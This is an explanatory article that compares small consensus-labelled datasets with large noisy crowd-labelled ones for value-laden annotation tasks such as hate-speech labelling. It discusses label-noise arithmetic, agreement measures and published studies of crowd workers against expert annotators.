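# Small consensus-labelled datasets versus large noisy crowd labels for value-laden tasks

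## What is being compared, and how label noise works

Software that filters abuse out of a comment section, or tells a chatbot which requests to decline, learns its standards from examples that people have labelled. This labelling is a value-laden task, meaning that the right answer depends partly on values. Two people can read a comment correctly and still disagree about whether it is hateful. Developers can pay a large number of annotators (people who label, compare or write examples for a model) to work quickly and alone, which yields many thousands of crowd labels. Or they can ask a few careful people to settle a few hundred items and keep only the labels that all or nearly all of them accept, known as consensus labels. Developers have long asked which method makes the better model for the same money. For value-laden tasks, the answer is less obvious than the usual advice to collect more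 data suggests.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), a statistical paper on how people label data, uses the example comment "You're being ridiculous." Suppose five workers on a crowdsourcing site each look at it for a few seconds. Three label it "offensive" and two label it "not offensive", so the developer records "offensive". Merging several labels into one is called aggregation, and choosing the label with the most votes is called majority vote. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) describes it as common practice for developers to merge the votes and then train an ordinary classifier on the merged labels.

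A panel would instead discuss the comment. Five people who know the site's rules read it and ask who said it to whom. One had pictured a quarrel between friends, and another a manager humiliating a subordinate. They may decide that mocking an opinion is acceptable but mocking a person is not, write that rule down, and label the comment "not offensive". This is a deliberated label, one that annotators reach after exchanging reasons. The panel may also fail to agree and drop the comment.

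The two datasets differ in four ways. The crowd's has far more items, and it may have only one person label each item, where the panel always has several. Panel members usually have more expertise, and they talk to each other. If a model trained on the panel's labels does better, any of these differences could be the cause. The dropped comments complicate the comparison further, because a dataset that keeps only agreed items has fewer hard cases. Few studies run the experiments needed to separate these effects. To isolate discussion, the same people would have to label the same items before and after talking. To isolate expertise, the crowd would have to label the panel's items, with as many people per item as the panel had.

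### Why annotators' labels differ

Random error is the simplest reason for two labels to differ. An annotator who does not find "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" offensive might mark it offensive by mistake one day and not offensive the next. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes such slips to momentary inattention or fatigue. They are not biased toward any particular label, so they average out as more people label the item.

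*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines systematic error as consistent, predictable deviation from the intended concept. Unclear instructions and shared blind spots both cause it. Suppose a site's rules count sarcastic contempt as an insult, and 60% of annotators miss the sarcasm in the comment "Whatever you say, boss." Adding votes then makes the result more likely to be wrong, from 60% with a single label to 68% with a majority of five and about 98% with a majority of 101. One person's private habits are a milder problem because they average out across many different annotators. They don't average out across many labels from the same annotator, so ten thousand labels from ten people still reflect those ten people's habits.

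In genuine disagreement, people read the item correctly but judge it differently. In the example from Chew and colleagues, two annotators each see "You're being ridiculous." twice. One marks it offensive both times and the other marks it inoffensive both times, and neither has made a mistake. More labels give a more precise estimate of how opinion divides, say 60 to 40, but they do not bring people closer to agreement. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that more data is also unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in people's preferences between chatbot answers. A majority vote on such an item discards the minority judgment.

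The sarcastic comment and the ridiculous one can produce identical votes, because a 60–40 split looks the same whether the 60 missed something or hold another view. To tell these apart, researchers have to go back to the annotators. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for 500 items from a language-inference task, where annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled each item and wrote a reason for every label. Two months later, the same four judged the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. A label counts as legitimate variation if it has a valid reason behind it, and otherwise as an error.

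Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data with a model that has a separate term for each source of variation. Annotator *i*'s own true answer for item *j* is a shared answer plus a personal deviation, μ_j + δ_ij. The label the annotator gives can differ from that answer because of the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies and momentary slips. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, most of the variation lay between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, against 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between labelling rounds). When they counted only labels that annotators themselves later rejected, the variation was much larger between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Whether hard items or unreliable annotators are more to blame therefore depends on what counts as an error. Language inference is also a fairly dry task,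 and there is no reason to expect the same proportions for insults.

Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues' *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) covers a task closer to values, identifying which human values lie behind an argument. One annotator may see equal opportunity behind a plea for a multi-party system, while another sees achievement and personal security. Most arguments were undisputed across the eight values and four annotators, with between 11 and 36 disputed arguments for every 100 undisputed ones, depending on the value. Homayounirad and colleagues point out that researchers usually settle disputes by majority vote or by discussion until annotators agree, and that both can obscure a real difference of interpretation. A panel that discusses its way to consensus therefore has no automatic advantage over a majority vote in preserving these differences.

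### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they usually do. The statistic is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

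Suppose Ann and Ben label the same 100 comments. Both flag the same 20 as insults and both pass the same 60. Each also flags ten that the other passes. They agree on 80 comments, so p_o is 0.80. Each flags 30% of comments, so by chance they would both flag 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and both pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes p_e 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

The correction matters most when insults are rare. Suppose that, out of 100 comments, both annotators flag the same two, each flags five more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 88. Raw agreement rises to 90%, but kappa falls to 0.23. Nearly all of that agreement is on comments that nobody would have flagged.

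Kappa measures only agreement. If Ann and Ben both miss sarcasm, they agree on every sarcastic comment and are wrong about all of them. A low kappa is just as hard to interpret, because careless labelling and sincere differences in values both lower it. Kappa almost inevitably rises when annotators discuss their labels until they agree.

### What a noisy label is worth

For random error there is exact arithmetic. Suppose each label is either "insult" or "not an insult", and each has the same chance e of coming out flipped. Take a candidate rule for spotting insults that is truly wrong on a fraction R of comments. The rule disagrees with a noisy label in two situations: the label is right and the rule is wrong, with probability (1 − e)R, or the label is flipped and the rule is right, with probability e(1 − R). The sum is

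e + R(1 − 2e).

This formula goes back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey of the theory, draws two consequences from it. First, a better rule still disagrees with the labels less often than a worse one, so noise does not change which rule comes out best in the long run. Second, the gap between the two rules shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size. With 30% of labels flipped, a rule that is wrong on 10% of comments disagrees with 34% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on 20% disagrees with 38%, so a gap of ten points shrinks to four.

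Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels. To see a gap that is 2.5 times smaller, a developer therefore needs 2.5² = 6.25 times as many labels. The theorem that Diochnos proves has the same form. To find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that is wrong on less than a fraction ε of items, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²)

labels, where |H| is the number of candidate rules. Turned round, n noisy labels carry roughly the information of n(1 − 2e)² clean ones. Ten thousand single labels at 30% error are worth about 10,000 × 0.4² = 1,600 clean labels.

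"Roughly" is needed because the theorem gives a number of labels that is sufficient but doesn't show whether fewer would do. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015), which treats the choice between clean and noisy data as a purchasing decision, proves a penalty that applies to every learning method. In its general form that penalty is only 1 − 2e, without the square, so the same 10,000 noisy labels would be worth at most 4,000 clean ones. The squared version is safer for a rough budget.

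A developer can also use the 10,000 labels to cover fewer items with several votes each. With five votes per item and a 30% error rate per vote, the majority is wrong 16.3% of the time. The resulting 2,000 majority labels are equivalent to 2,000 × (1 − 0.326)², or about 900 clean labels. The results for other ways of dividing the 10,000 labels follow.

| Votes per item | Items | Error after majority vote | Worth in clean labels |
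|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30% | 1,600 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 22% | about 1,080 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 16% | about 900 |
| 9 | 1,111 | 10% | about 720 |
| 25 | 400 | 2% | about 370 |

As the labels get cleaner down the table, the dataset gets worse. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) reached a similar conclusion in theory, finding that buying enough votes to make every label reliable costs slightly more than learning from single noisy labels. Fixed-budget experiments in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) also favoured single labels. Heinecke and Reyzin still collect votes on a small set of items, which they use to find the most accurate annotators, and then have those people label everything else once.

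A panel does even worse by this arithmetic. If one panel label costs as much as 20 single labels, the budget buys only 500 panel labels. Even if all 500 were correct, the crowd would have to be wrong about 39% of the time, close to the error rate of random guessing, for the two datasets to be equally useful. Anyone who prefers the small dataset must therefore believe that the large one has a problem other than random error.

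*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) provides a rough check on the formula. Khan and Misri trained a small model to read a message and pick an option, such as the department that should handle it, on up to 2,818 examples. When they replaced 20% of the labels with random wrong ones, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.5%, about the same as training on 1,100 clean examples. Each label in the noisy set was therefore worth 0.39 of a clean one, or 0.34 in a run with half the data. The formula gives 0.36. The close match is partly luck, since many of the questions had more than two options and each figure comes from one training run. Khan and Misri trust only the order of magnitude. A language model wrote all the labels, so the experiment is not evidence about how people make labelling errors.

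Wrong labels do much more damage when they agree with each other. For their other kind of noise, they gave each mislabelled example the option that the model already tended to confuse with the right answer, instead of scattering the wrong labels, so questions about logging in were labelled as questions about passwords. The share of wrong labels was still 20%, but accuracy fell to 79.4%, and a noisy label was now worth 0.16 of a clean one.

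The experiment also shows why label noise sometimes seems harmless. Khan and Misri detected no loss of accuracy with 10% of labels flipped at random, but the last quarter of their clean data had not raised accuracy either. Once a model is on the flat part of its learning curve, a developer can lose the information in many labels without noticing, or add thousands more labels with little gain in accuracy.

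### Where the arithmetic stops applying

The calculation assumes that annotators err independently of each other, that their errors are not systematically biased, that new items are cheap, and that each item has a true answer.

The condition that items are cheap is easy to meet, because a platform has millions of comments. Labelling each comment once works better than collecting five votes on it as long as finding another comment costs less than about 1.2 times as much as a single label. Above that price, five votes work better, which is why they make more sense for items such as medical scans. The other three conditions are harder to meet in value-laden tasks.

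Annotators who share a background, or a badly written instruction, tend to mislabel the same comments. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, an average over five of them is no steadier than an average over 1.7 independent people. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) showed that majority vote recovers the true labels as well as any method could, but only while annotation noise stays within certain limits.

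Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they limit how accurate a model can become, however many labels it is trained on. Suppose one comment in ten is sarcastic and most annotators misread those comments. A model that fits their labels will be wrong about that tenth, whether it is trained on 10,000 labels or ten million. A panel that recognises the sarcasm and labels only 500 comments supplies about 50 correct examples of it. This is the best argument for the small dataset, but it holds only if the experts don't make the same errors as the crowd.

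The flip rate e has meaning only if each item has a true answer. If 40% of competent readers find a comment acceptable, a developer can call their labels errors and set e to 0.4, and the formula will then value each label at one twenty-fifth of a clean one. This assumes that the majority is correct. A developer who wants the model to reflect how opinion divides would not regard those labels as noise.

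### How labels enter training

Developers train models on labels in three ways. In a classifier, the label is the target. The model sees a comment, predicts "insult" or "not an insult", and training adjusts it until its predictions match the labels. The arithmetic describes this case. In a preference comparison, an annotator reads two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then either train a reward model, which is a classifier that predicts which response people prefer and whose scores guide further training, or adjust the language model on the comparisons directly, a method known as direct preference optimisation. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) showed that random flips have the same effect here. With n comparisons, d adjustable parameters and a flip rate of e, its bound on the remaining error scales as (1/(1 − 2e)) × √(d/n),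 so keeping that bound at its noise-free level again takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. The proof assumes random flips at a known rate and a single underlying scale of quality, which are strong assumptions about people's values. In a written demonstration, an annotator writes the answer the model should give, and developers fine-tune the model on it, meaning they train an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A demonstration has no flip rate, because an answer can be poor in many ways, in tone or substance. Five annotators' answers to the same question also can't be combined by majority vote, so somebody has to pick one or rewrite it.

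## Crowd workers and experts on tasks with an agreed answer

Most of the evidence in favour of crowd labels comes from tasks whose answers can be checked. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) ran an early test of crowd labelling on five language tasks that already had reference answers. They used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for small payments, and had ten workers label each item independently. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

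Four of the tasks have fairly definite answers, and the workers did well on them. They rated how similar two words are (boy and lad, noon and string), and the average of ten workers correlated at 0.952 with published ratings, compared with 0.958 in an earlier study. They decided which of two events in a text came first, and a simple vote matched the reference answer 94% of the time. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the vote matched the reference 89.7% of the time, a little below the 91% and 96% agreement that earlier studies had found among experts. Finally, they picked the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, and the vote differed from the reference only once. In that case, the reference had wrongly labelled the Egyptian president as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers rejected that label.

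### How many workers equal one expert

The fifth task, rating the emotions in news headlines, is the closest to a value-laden one. Workers read 100 headlines, such as "Outcry at N Korea 'nuclear test'", and scored each from 0 to 100 for six emotions. They also scored valence, meaning how positive or negative the headline was overall. Six experts had already scored the same headlines in the same way. Snow and colleagues measured how closely each rater's scores correlated with the average of five experts. They then averaged the scores of groups of two to ten workers to find how many were needed to match a typical single expert.

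| Rating | One expert | One worker | Average of ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | more than 10 |
| Valence | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Average of the six emotions | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 4 |

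Overall, four workers equalled one expert. Since 7,000 ratings had cost $2, Snow and colleagues calculated that a dollar bought 875 expert-quality labels. A single expert was better than a single worker on every emotion, though only slightly on anger. On fear, even ten workers did not match one expert.

Comparing one expert with an average of several workers favours the workers, because averaging would help the experts too. A standard formula from psychometrics gives the expected gain from each added rater, and it reproduces the workers' figures closely. By this formula, the average of two experts would reach about 0.68 across the six emotions, the same as ten workers. On fear, about 15 workers would have matched one expert. The formula also suggests that the crowd's average stops improving at around 0.77, however many workers a developer adds, and that four or five averaged experts would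 reach that level. This ceiling may not be due to error, because the workers are measured against an average of experts, so anything that experts as a group see differently from the public counts against the workers.

Snow and colleagues also trained a simple word-counting classifier on the 100 headlines and tested it on 900 others. For five of the seven ratings, training on one set of crowd labels produced a better classifier than training on one expert's labels. They suggest this is because several workers contribute to each crowd set and their habits partly cancel, whereas a single expert's habits affect every label. For joy, even ten workers' labels did slightly worse than one expert's (correlations of 0.125 and 0.130). The result is mainly of historical interest, because all the correlations were low, between 0.06 and 0.25, and language models have long since replaced such classifiers.

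### Correcting workers against a small expert set

Some workers are careless, and a few people often label most of the items. Snow and colleagues therefore used items with known answers to estimate how each worker responds when the true answer is yes and when it is no, and weighted the votes accordingly. In the simplest version, a worker who is right with probability p gets the weight log(p / (1 − p)). This weight is 2.2 for a worker who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one worker at 90% outvotes five at 60%. A worker who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

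The correction raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and by 3.4 on the order of events, averaged over groups of two to ten workers. A version for numerical scores improved the emotion ratings by only 0.6%. The correction is a hybrid of the two approaches, since it uses a small expert set to grade the crowd. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) similarly uses prior estimates of each labeller's accuracy to decide when an item has enough votes. In simulations, this allowed the same budget to cover about 23% to 50% more examples, depending on how reliable the labellers were.

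### One label each, or several

When each item has only one label, a developer can't compare workers with each other, so the method in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* compares them with a model's predictions. The developer trains the model on all the raw labels, gives less weight to workers who often disagree with it, and trains again. Two rounds of training were enough. The paper also proves that labelling every item once is the best use of a fixed budget if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

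In the experiments, labelling each example once worked best even with far worse workers than that. One test used photographs of ten kinds of object and simulated workers, a fifth of whom were always right while the rest guessed. Only 28% of the labels were correct, but one label per photograph still gave the best results. With an older method, which estimates reliability only from workers' agreement with each other, results improved as the number of votes rose from one to five. The advice to label once therefore depends partly on how the developer handles the noise.

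Single labels also gave better results on real crowd labels for MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. With all nine votes per photograph, majority vote scored 0.433 and the new method scored 0.451, while training on the reference labels scored 0.512, on a measure that counts both missed objects and false alarms. Nine votes should remove most random error, so the remaining gap between the crowd and reference labels probably comes largely from mistakes that workers shared.

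Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, came to the opposite conclusion about relabelling. They trained a network to read handwritten digits from labels they had deliberately corrupted. With 20% or 40% of labels wrong, about five labels per image worked best. The best number rose to 11 at 60% noise and 15 at 80%, where networks given one or three labels per image learned nothing. Too many repeats wasted labels. At 20% noise, the network needed 5.5 million labels in total to reach 99% accuracy with three per image, and 21 million with eleven.

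The set-up explains part of the disagreement. The digit collection has only 60,000 training images, so a network trained on millions of labels is shown the same images repeatedly, each time with newly drawn labels. Collecting one label per image is supposed to let the labels cover more images, but this collection had no more to add. Bertram and colleagues also used ordinary training with no correction for noise.

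Their poker experiment is harder to explain away. A network had to predict which of two hands was stronger after three shared cards, and each label came from dealing the last two cards at random. Although new hands are practically unlimited, networks trained on labels from single deals learned faster at first but ended up less accurate than networks trained on labels from several deals. The effective-sample formula assumes that training makes good use of noisy labels, which may not be true for an ordinary network.

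At low noise, the best policy was to vary the number of votes per image. Bertram and colleagues asked for another label only while the votes so far were inconclusive. At 20% noise, this policy averaged three labels per image, and the network reached 99.3% accuracy with about a quarter of the labels it needed when every image got five.

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, used labels from real people on four tasks, including deciding whether a post is offensive. With a budget of 12,000 labels, they trained models of three sizes on either 12,000 examples with one label each or 4,000 examples with a majority vote of three. Single labels gave better results on every task with every model, averaging 81.5 points against 80.4 on offensive posts. They also tried labelling 10,000 examples once and using the other 2,000 labels to get two more opinions on each of the 1,000 examples that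 were hardest for the model to fit. This helped slightly on language inference (59.1 against 58.7) and made almost no difference on offensive posts (81.6). Using the reference label for all 12,000 posts gave only 82.0, so cleaner labels could improve results only slightly on this task.

### Labels for test sets

Developers usually take more care over test labels than training labels, and they often collect several votes for each test item. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label for each of many items gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers.

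If each label is right with probability q and the better classifier leads by ε in true accuracy, its expected lead on a test with noisy labels is (2q − 1)ε. Using the majority of three votes per item multiplies this lead by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items cuts the sampling error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so the extra items help more. Dorner and Hardt have no proof for small budgets, but single labels consistently came out best when they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically.

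The result concerns only how classifiers rank, so a developer who needs to know a classifier's actual error rate still has to correct for the noise or buy cleaner labels. The advice can fail when unlabelled items are expensive, or when label errors favour the worse classifier, as they could if that classifier and the workers who label the test set both miss sarcasm.

### Choosing between good labels and weak ones

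In the experiments so far, every label costs the same. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, set notional prices of $1 for a good label and $0.10 for a weak one. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an open language model, on questions with two possible answers, first with the weak labels and then with the good ones.

- Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels.
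- From $256 to $512, a mix of weak and good labels did best.
- From $1,024, it was best to buy only good labels.

Mallen and Belrose explain the pattern by where training levels off. A small budget buys too few good labels to train the model well, but weak labels can still improve it somewhat. Once there are enough weak labels for training to level off, extra money improves the model more if it is spent on good labels. On three of the tasks, accuracy with the best split of the budget between weak and good labels rose from 70% at $65 to 77% at $257, 82% at $1,025 and 87% at $4,097.

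If the weak labels' errors were purely random, good labels would probably not outperform them at $1,024. That sum buys 10,240 weak labels, which at 30% random error would be about as useful as 1,600 good ones. But the weak labels came from a much smaller language model, whose mistakes follow a pattern that the larger model can learn. Crowd workers' errors are at least partly independent, so the dollar thresholds don't transfer to them.

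The thresholds also depend on the model. On a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, between 256 and 1,024 good examples elicited most of the larger Llama-3 70B's capability, but the 8B model needed more. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model of the time, reached 92% with ten examples. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) makes a related comparison, with newer figures for how many labels small trained classifiers need to match a prompted system. They needed at most 20 per category to sort bank customers' questions into 77 kinds, about 95 for tweets and about 500 for complaints about financial companies. Whether a few hundred labels are enough to beat a prompt therefore depends on the task.

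### Merging labels or keeping them separate

A developer who has already paid for several labels per item can merge them or train on all of them. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, compared the two in theory. In their model each of n items gets m labels, and all annotators apply the same underlying rule but slip more often on items near its borderline. The question is how far the rule that a classifier learns will stray from the true one. In the standard case, the variance of that error is roughly

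c / (n·m) with separate labels, and c′ / (n·√m) with majority votes,

where c and c′ are constants. Going from one annotator per item to 16 cuts the variance 16-fold if the developer keeps the labels separate, and about fourfold if the developer merges them. A majority label reveals where the borderline lies only on items where the vote could have gone either way, and such items become rarer as votes are added.

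The faster rate holds only if training assumes the correct relationship between how clear-cut an item is and how often annotators get it right. If that assumption is wrong, the variance with separate labels stops falling as annotators are added, while majority votes still improve results at the slower rate. This is a good reason to merge labels when little is known about the annotators. Cheng and colleagues also show that developers can recover the faster rate by estimating each annotator's reliability, provided the estimates are accurate.

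Merging labels by majority vote has another drawback, which matters more for value-laden tasks. The classifier learns how likely a majority is to call a comment an insult, and that probability is closer to 0% or 100% than the share of readers who would. If 60% of readers would call a comment an insult, a majority vote among many of them will almost always label it one, so the classifier becomes nearly certain that the comment is an insult even though readers disagree.

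Cheng and colleagues tested the theory on 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, with 39 crowd labels each. Separate labels gave fewer errors and more realistic probabilities. The same was true on 441 hard images from a larger collection, but there was little difference on the full 10,000, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of them. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) compared the same two treatments and, according to Dorner and Hardt, favoured separate labels where disagreement is common. Cheng and colleagues' theory predicts the widest gap on less noisy problems, so the two papers don't quite agree on where separate labels help most.

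### When no expert answer defines correctness

All these results depend on a definition of the right answer. For digits and birds it is a fact, and for the emotion ratings it is an average of experts' ratings. For offensive posts, Chen and colleagues used the dataset's own label or a majority vote, while Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one most of the whole crowd population would choose.

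A developer who accepts the crowd's majority as the standard can keep much of the advice. A model trained on many comments labelled once each will then probably predict the majority's verdict better than one trained on fewer comments with several votes each. But whether the crowd or the panel is the standard, the other is wrong by definition wherever they differ, so neither test can show whose judgment is better.

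Expert ratings can be an easy standard to meet when the experts disagree with one another. On anger, a typical expert's ratings correlated at only 0.46 with the other experts' average. This low agreement is partly why two crowd workers were enough to exceed that figure.

The methods for correcting workers also become harder to defend. Someone who reliably gives the opposite answer to the experts on which of two events came first has probably misread the instructions, so reversing their answers recovers useful information. But someone who reliably disagrees with the experts on whether a joke about religion is acceptable may hold a different view, and reversing their answers counts them as support for the position they reject. The method in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* needs no expert answers, but it treats disagreement with the model as unreliability, and the model has learned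 mostly from the prevailing view.

Labelling each comment once also leaves no record of disagreement about any particular comment, so the developer can't pick out the comments that divided people and ask them why. A classifier trained on many similar comments can still learn that about 40% of labels differ from the majority, which it couldn't learn from majority votes alone.

The theorem of Cheng and colleagues allows annotators to differ in reliability but assumes that they all apply the same rule. Annotators who disagree about whether mocking a person's opinion is acceptable are applying different rules. In that case, the theorem does not guarantee that models learn faster from separate labels or that majority votes are robust.

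Purificato and colleagues regard expert and reference labels as subject to the same human uncertainty as any others, and they cost much more. When nine workers outvoted the reference label on a sentence about the Egyptian president, Snow and colleagues could see from the sentence that the workers were right. But if workers and an expert panel disagreed about whether a comment is hateful, rereading the comment might not settle the disagreement.

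## Hate speech labelled by activists and by crowd workers

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, compared two groups of annotators on labelling hate speech, a task where rereading the text often doesn't settle which label is right. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, and workers recruited without selection on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing site, labelled the same tweets. Waseem calls the activists experts because they know hate speech in theory and in practice.

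The activists had a checklist of tests for hate speech and could skip a tweet if they were unsure. The crowd workers saw only tweets that the activists had not skipped, and had to label all of them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, describes both groups as trained, but Waseem mentions the checklist only for the activists. To protect the activists' privacy, Waseem pooled their labels as if one person had given them, which hides any disagreement among them.

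| Source of labels | Racist | Sexist | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 1.41% | 13.08% | 0.70% | 84.19% |
| Workers, majority vote | 5.80% | 19.00% | 1.50% | 71.94% |
| Workers, unanimous tweets only | 0.69% | 14.02% | 0.11% | 85.15% |

The activists found hate speech in 15% of the tweets and the workers' majority found it in 26%, though one might expect activists to flag more. Flagging too much also does harm, particularly as classifiers trained on such data tend to flag African-American English more often. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found this for all five Twitter datasets they tested in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*.

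The crowd workers agreed with each other moderately well (kappa 0.57), but their majority label agreed less well with the activists' label (kappa 0.34). Given how often each group used each label, a kappa of 0.34 means the two labels matched on roughly three tweets in four.

If the workers had shared the activists' standard and made only random errors, their majority labels would have matched the activists' labels more closely than individual workers' labels matched each other. The workers must have shared something that the activists did not, perhaps a misunderstanding or a different view of what counts as hate.

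### What a unanimity filter removes

On tweets where all the workers gave the same label, kappa with the activists rose to 0.70, compared with 0.34 for majority labels. Waseem concludes that full agreement among amateurs can produce relatively good labels. But every unanimous label is also a majority label, so requiring unanimity raises kappa by removing the tweets that divided the workers, not by correcting any labels.

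Those tweets were disproportionately hateful. The share labelled racist falls from 5.80% under majority vote to 0.69% under unanimity, about half the activists' figure. Based on the shares in the table, a tweet with a majority for "neither" was about ten times as likely to be unanimous as one with a majority for "racist", but only 1.6 times as likely as one with a majority for "sexist". A developer who kept only the unanimous tweets would get almost the same overall share of hate speech as the activists found (14.8% against 15.2%) and could easily take that as a sign of quality, even though the dataset would contain at most 48 racist tweets.

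In newer data too, annotators agree less often on hostile or offensive content than on other content. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. In a pilot of 200 comments, with six workers on each, the workers were unanimous on 63% of the comments that the majority judged not hostile, but on only 30% of those it judged hostile. Keeping only the unanimous comments would have cut the hostile share from 22% to about 12%. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators of HateXplain, another hate speech dataset, disagreed on 67.9% of offensive posts and 35.5% of normal ones.

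If a classifier is trained only on unanimously labelled items, its training data will contain few of the borderline cases it will later have to classify. Testing a classifier only on unanimously labelled items will overstate its accuracy.

### Whether the activists' labels train better classifiers

Waseem also claims that systems trained on expert labels outperform those trained on amateur labels. Waseem trained classifiers on features such as word and character sequences. Each round used four fifths of the tweets for training and the rest for testing. The measure was F1, which combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right with the share of cases it finds. With the same features, the classifier scored 91.24 on the activists' labels and 86.39 on the workers' majority labels.

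However, each classifier predicted labels from its own source, so the two tests were different. The difference shows in the baselines, which match the score a program would get by answering "neither" to every tweet. That score is higher on the activists' labels because the activists found less hate.

| | Activists' labels | Workers' majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline F1 | 77.77 | 70.84 |
| Classifier's F1 | 91.24 | 86.39 |
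| Gain over baseline | 13.47 | 15.55 |
| Share of the baseline's error removed | 61% | 53% |

Training on the workers' labels gives the larger gain over baseline, while training on the activists' labels removes a larger share of the error. There is no good reason to prefer either measure, so the experiment doesn't establish which labels train better classifiers. The workers' baseline is also a little odd, because it implies that 79.8% of their labels were "neither", while Waseem reports 71.94% for the majority vote and doesn't explain the difference.

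Rare classes make the scores even harder to interpret. A classifier that missed every racist tweet would lose only about 1.4 points of accuracy on the activists' labels. Waseem noticed that some features scored well without ever identifying the rarer classes, and recommended a measure that penalises this. Classifiers may also learn to recognise authors. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* that one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets in an earlier dataset drawn from the same collection.

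A fairer experiment would score both classifiers on the same labels. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) did this in *ModelCitizens* with a different pair of annotator groups. They asked crowd workers whether posts about eight groups, such as Muslims or women, would be toxic to the group discussed. Three members of that group and three outsiders rated each post. They disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders flagged more posts overall but missed more harm in posts about Asian people.

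Suvarna and colleagues then fine-tuned the same language model on each set of labels and tested every version against the group members' labels. Accuracy was 75.2% after training on members' labels, 74.9% after training on a majority of all six, and 72.3% after training on outsiders' labels. The first two are effectively tied, since they differ by only two of the 669 test posts. The 2.9-point gap between members and outsiders is more credible but still small, and testing against members' labels favours the model trained on them. The gap is much smaller than a 27.5% disagreement rate might suggest, probably because the model learns mostly from the posts on which both sides agree.

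### Experts, or people with a position

Later papers have overinterpreted Waseem's result. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), which treats lived experience as a form of expertise, cites it as evidence that activists' perspectives yield "better aligned models", but that alignment was with the activists' own labels. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) reports that amateurs were more likely to "mislabel" tweets as racist or sexist, which assumes that the activists were right. It also repeats a caution that activists may have their own biases.

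The activists are arguably experts. Somebody who has spent years dealing with racist abuse will recognise both coded insults and harmless uses of alarming words. This expertise would explain their lower flagging rate, but a narrower definition of hate speech than the public's would explain it equally well, and Waseem's data cannot separate the two.

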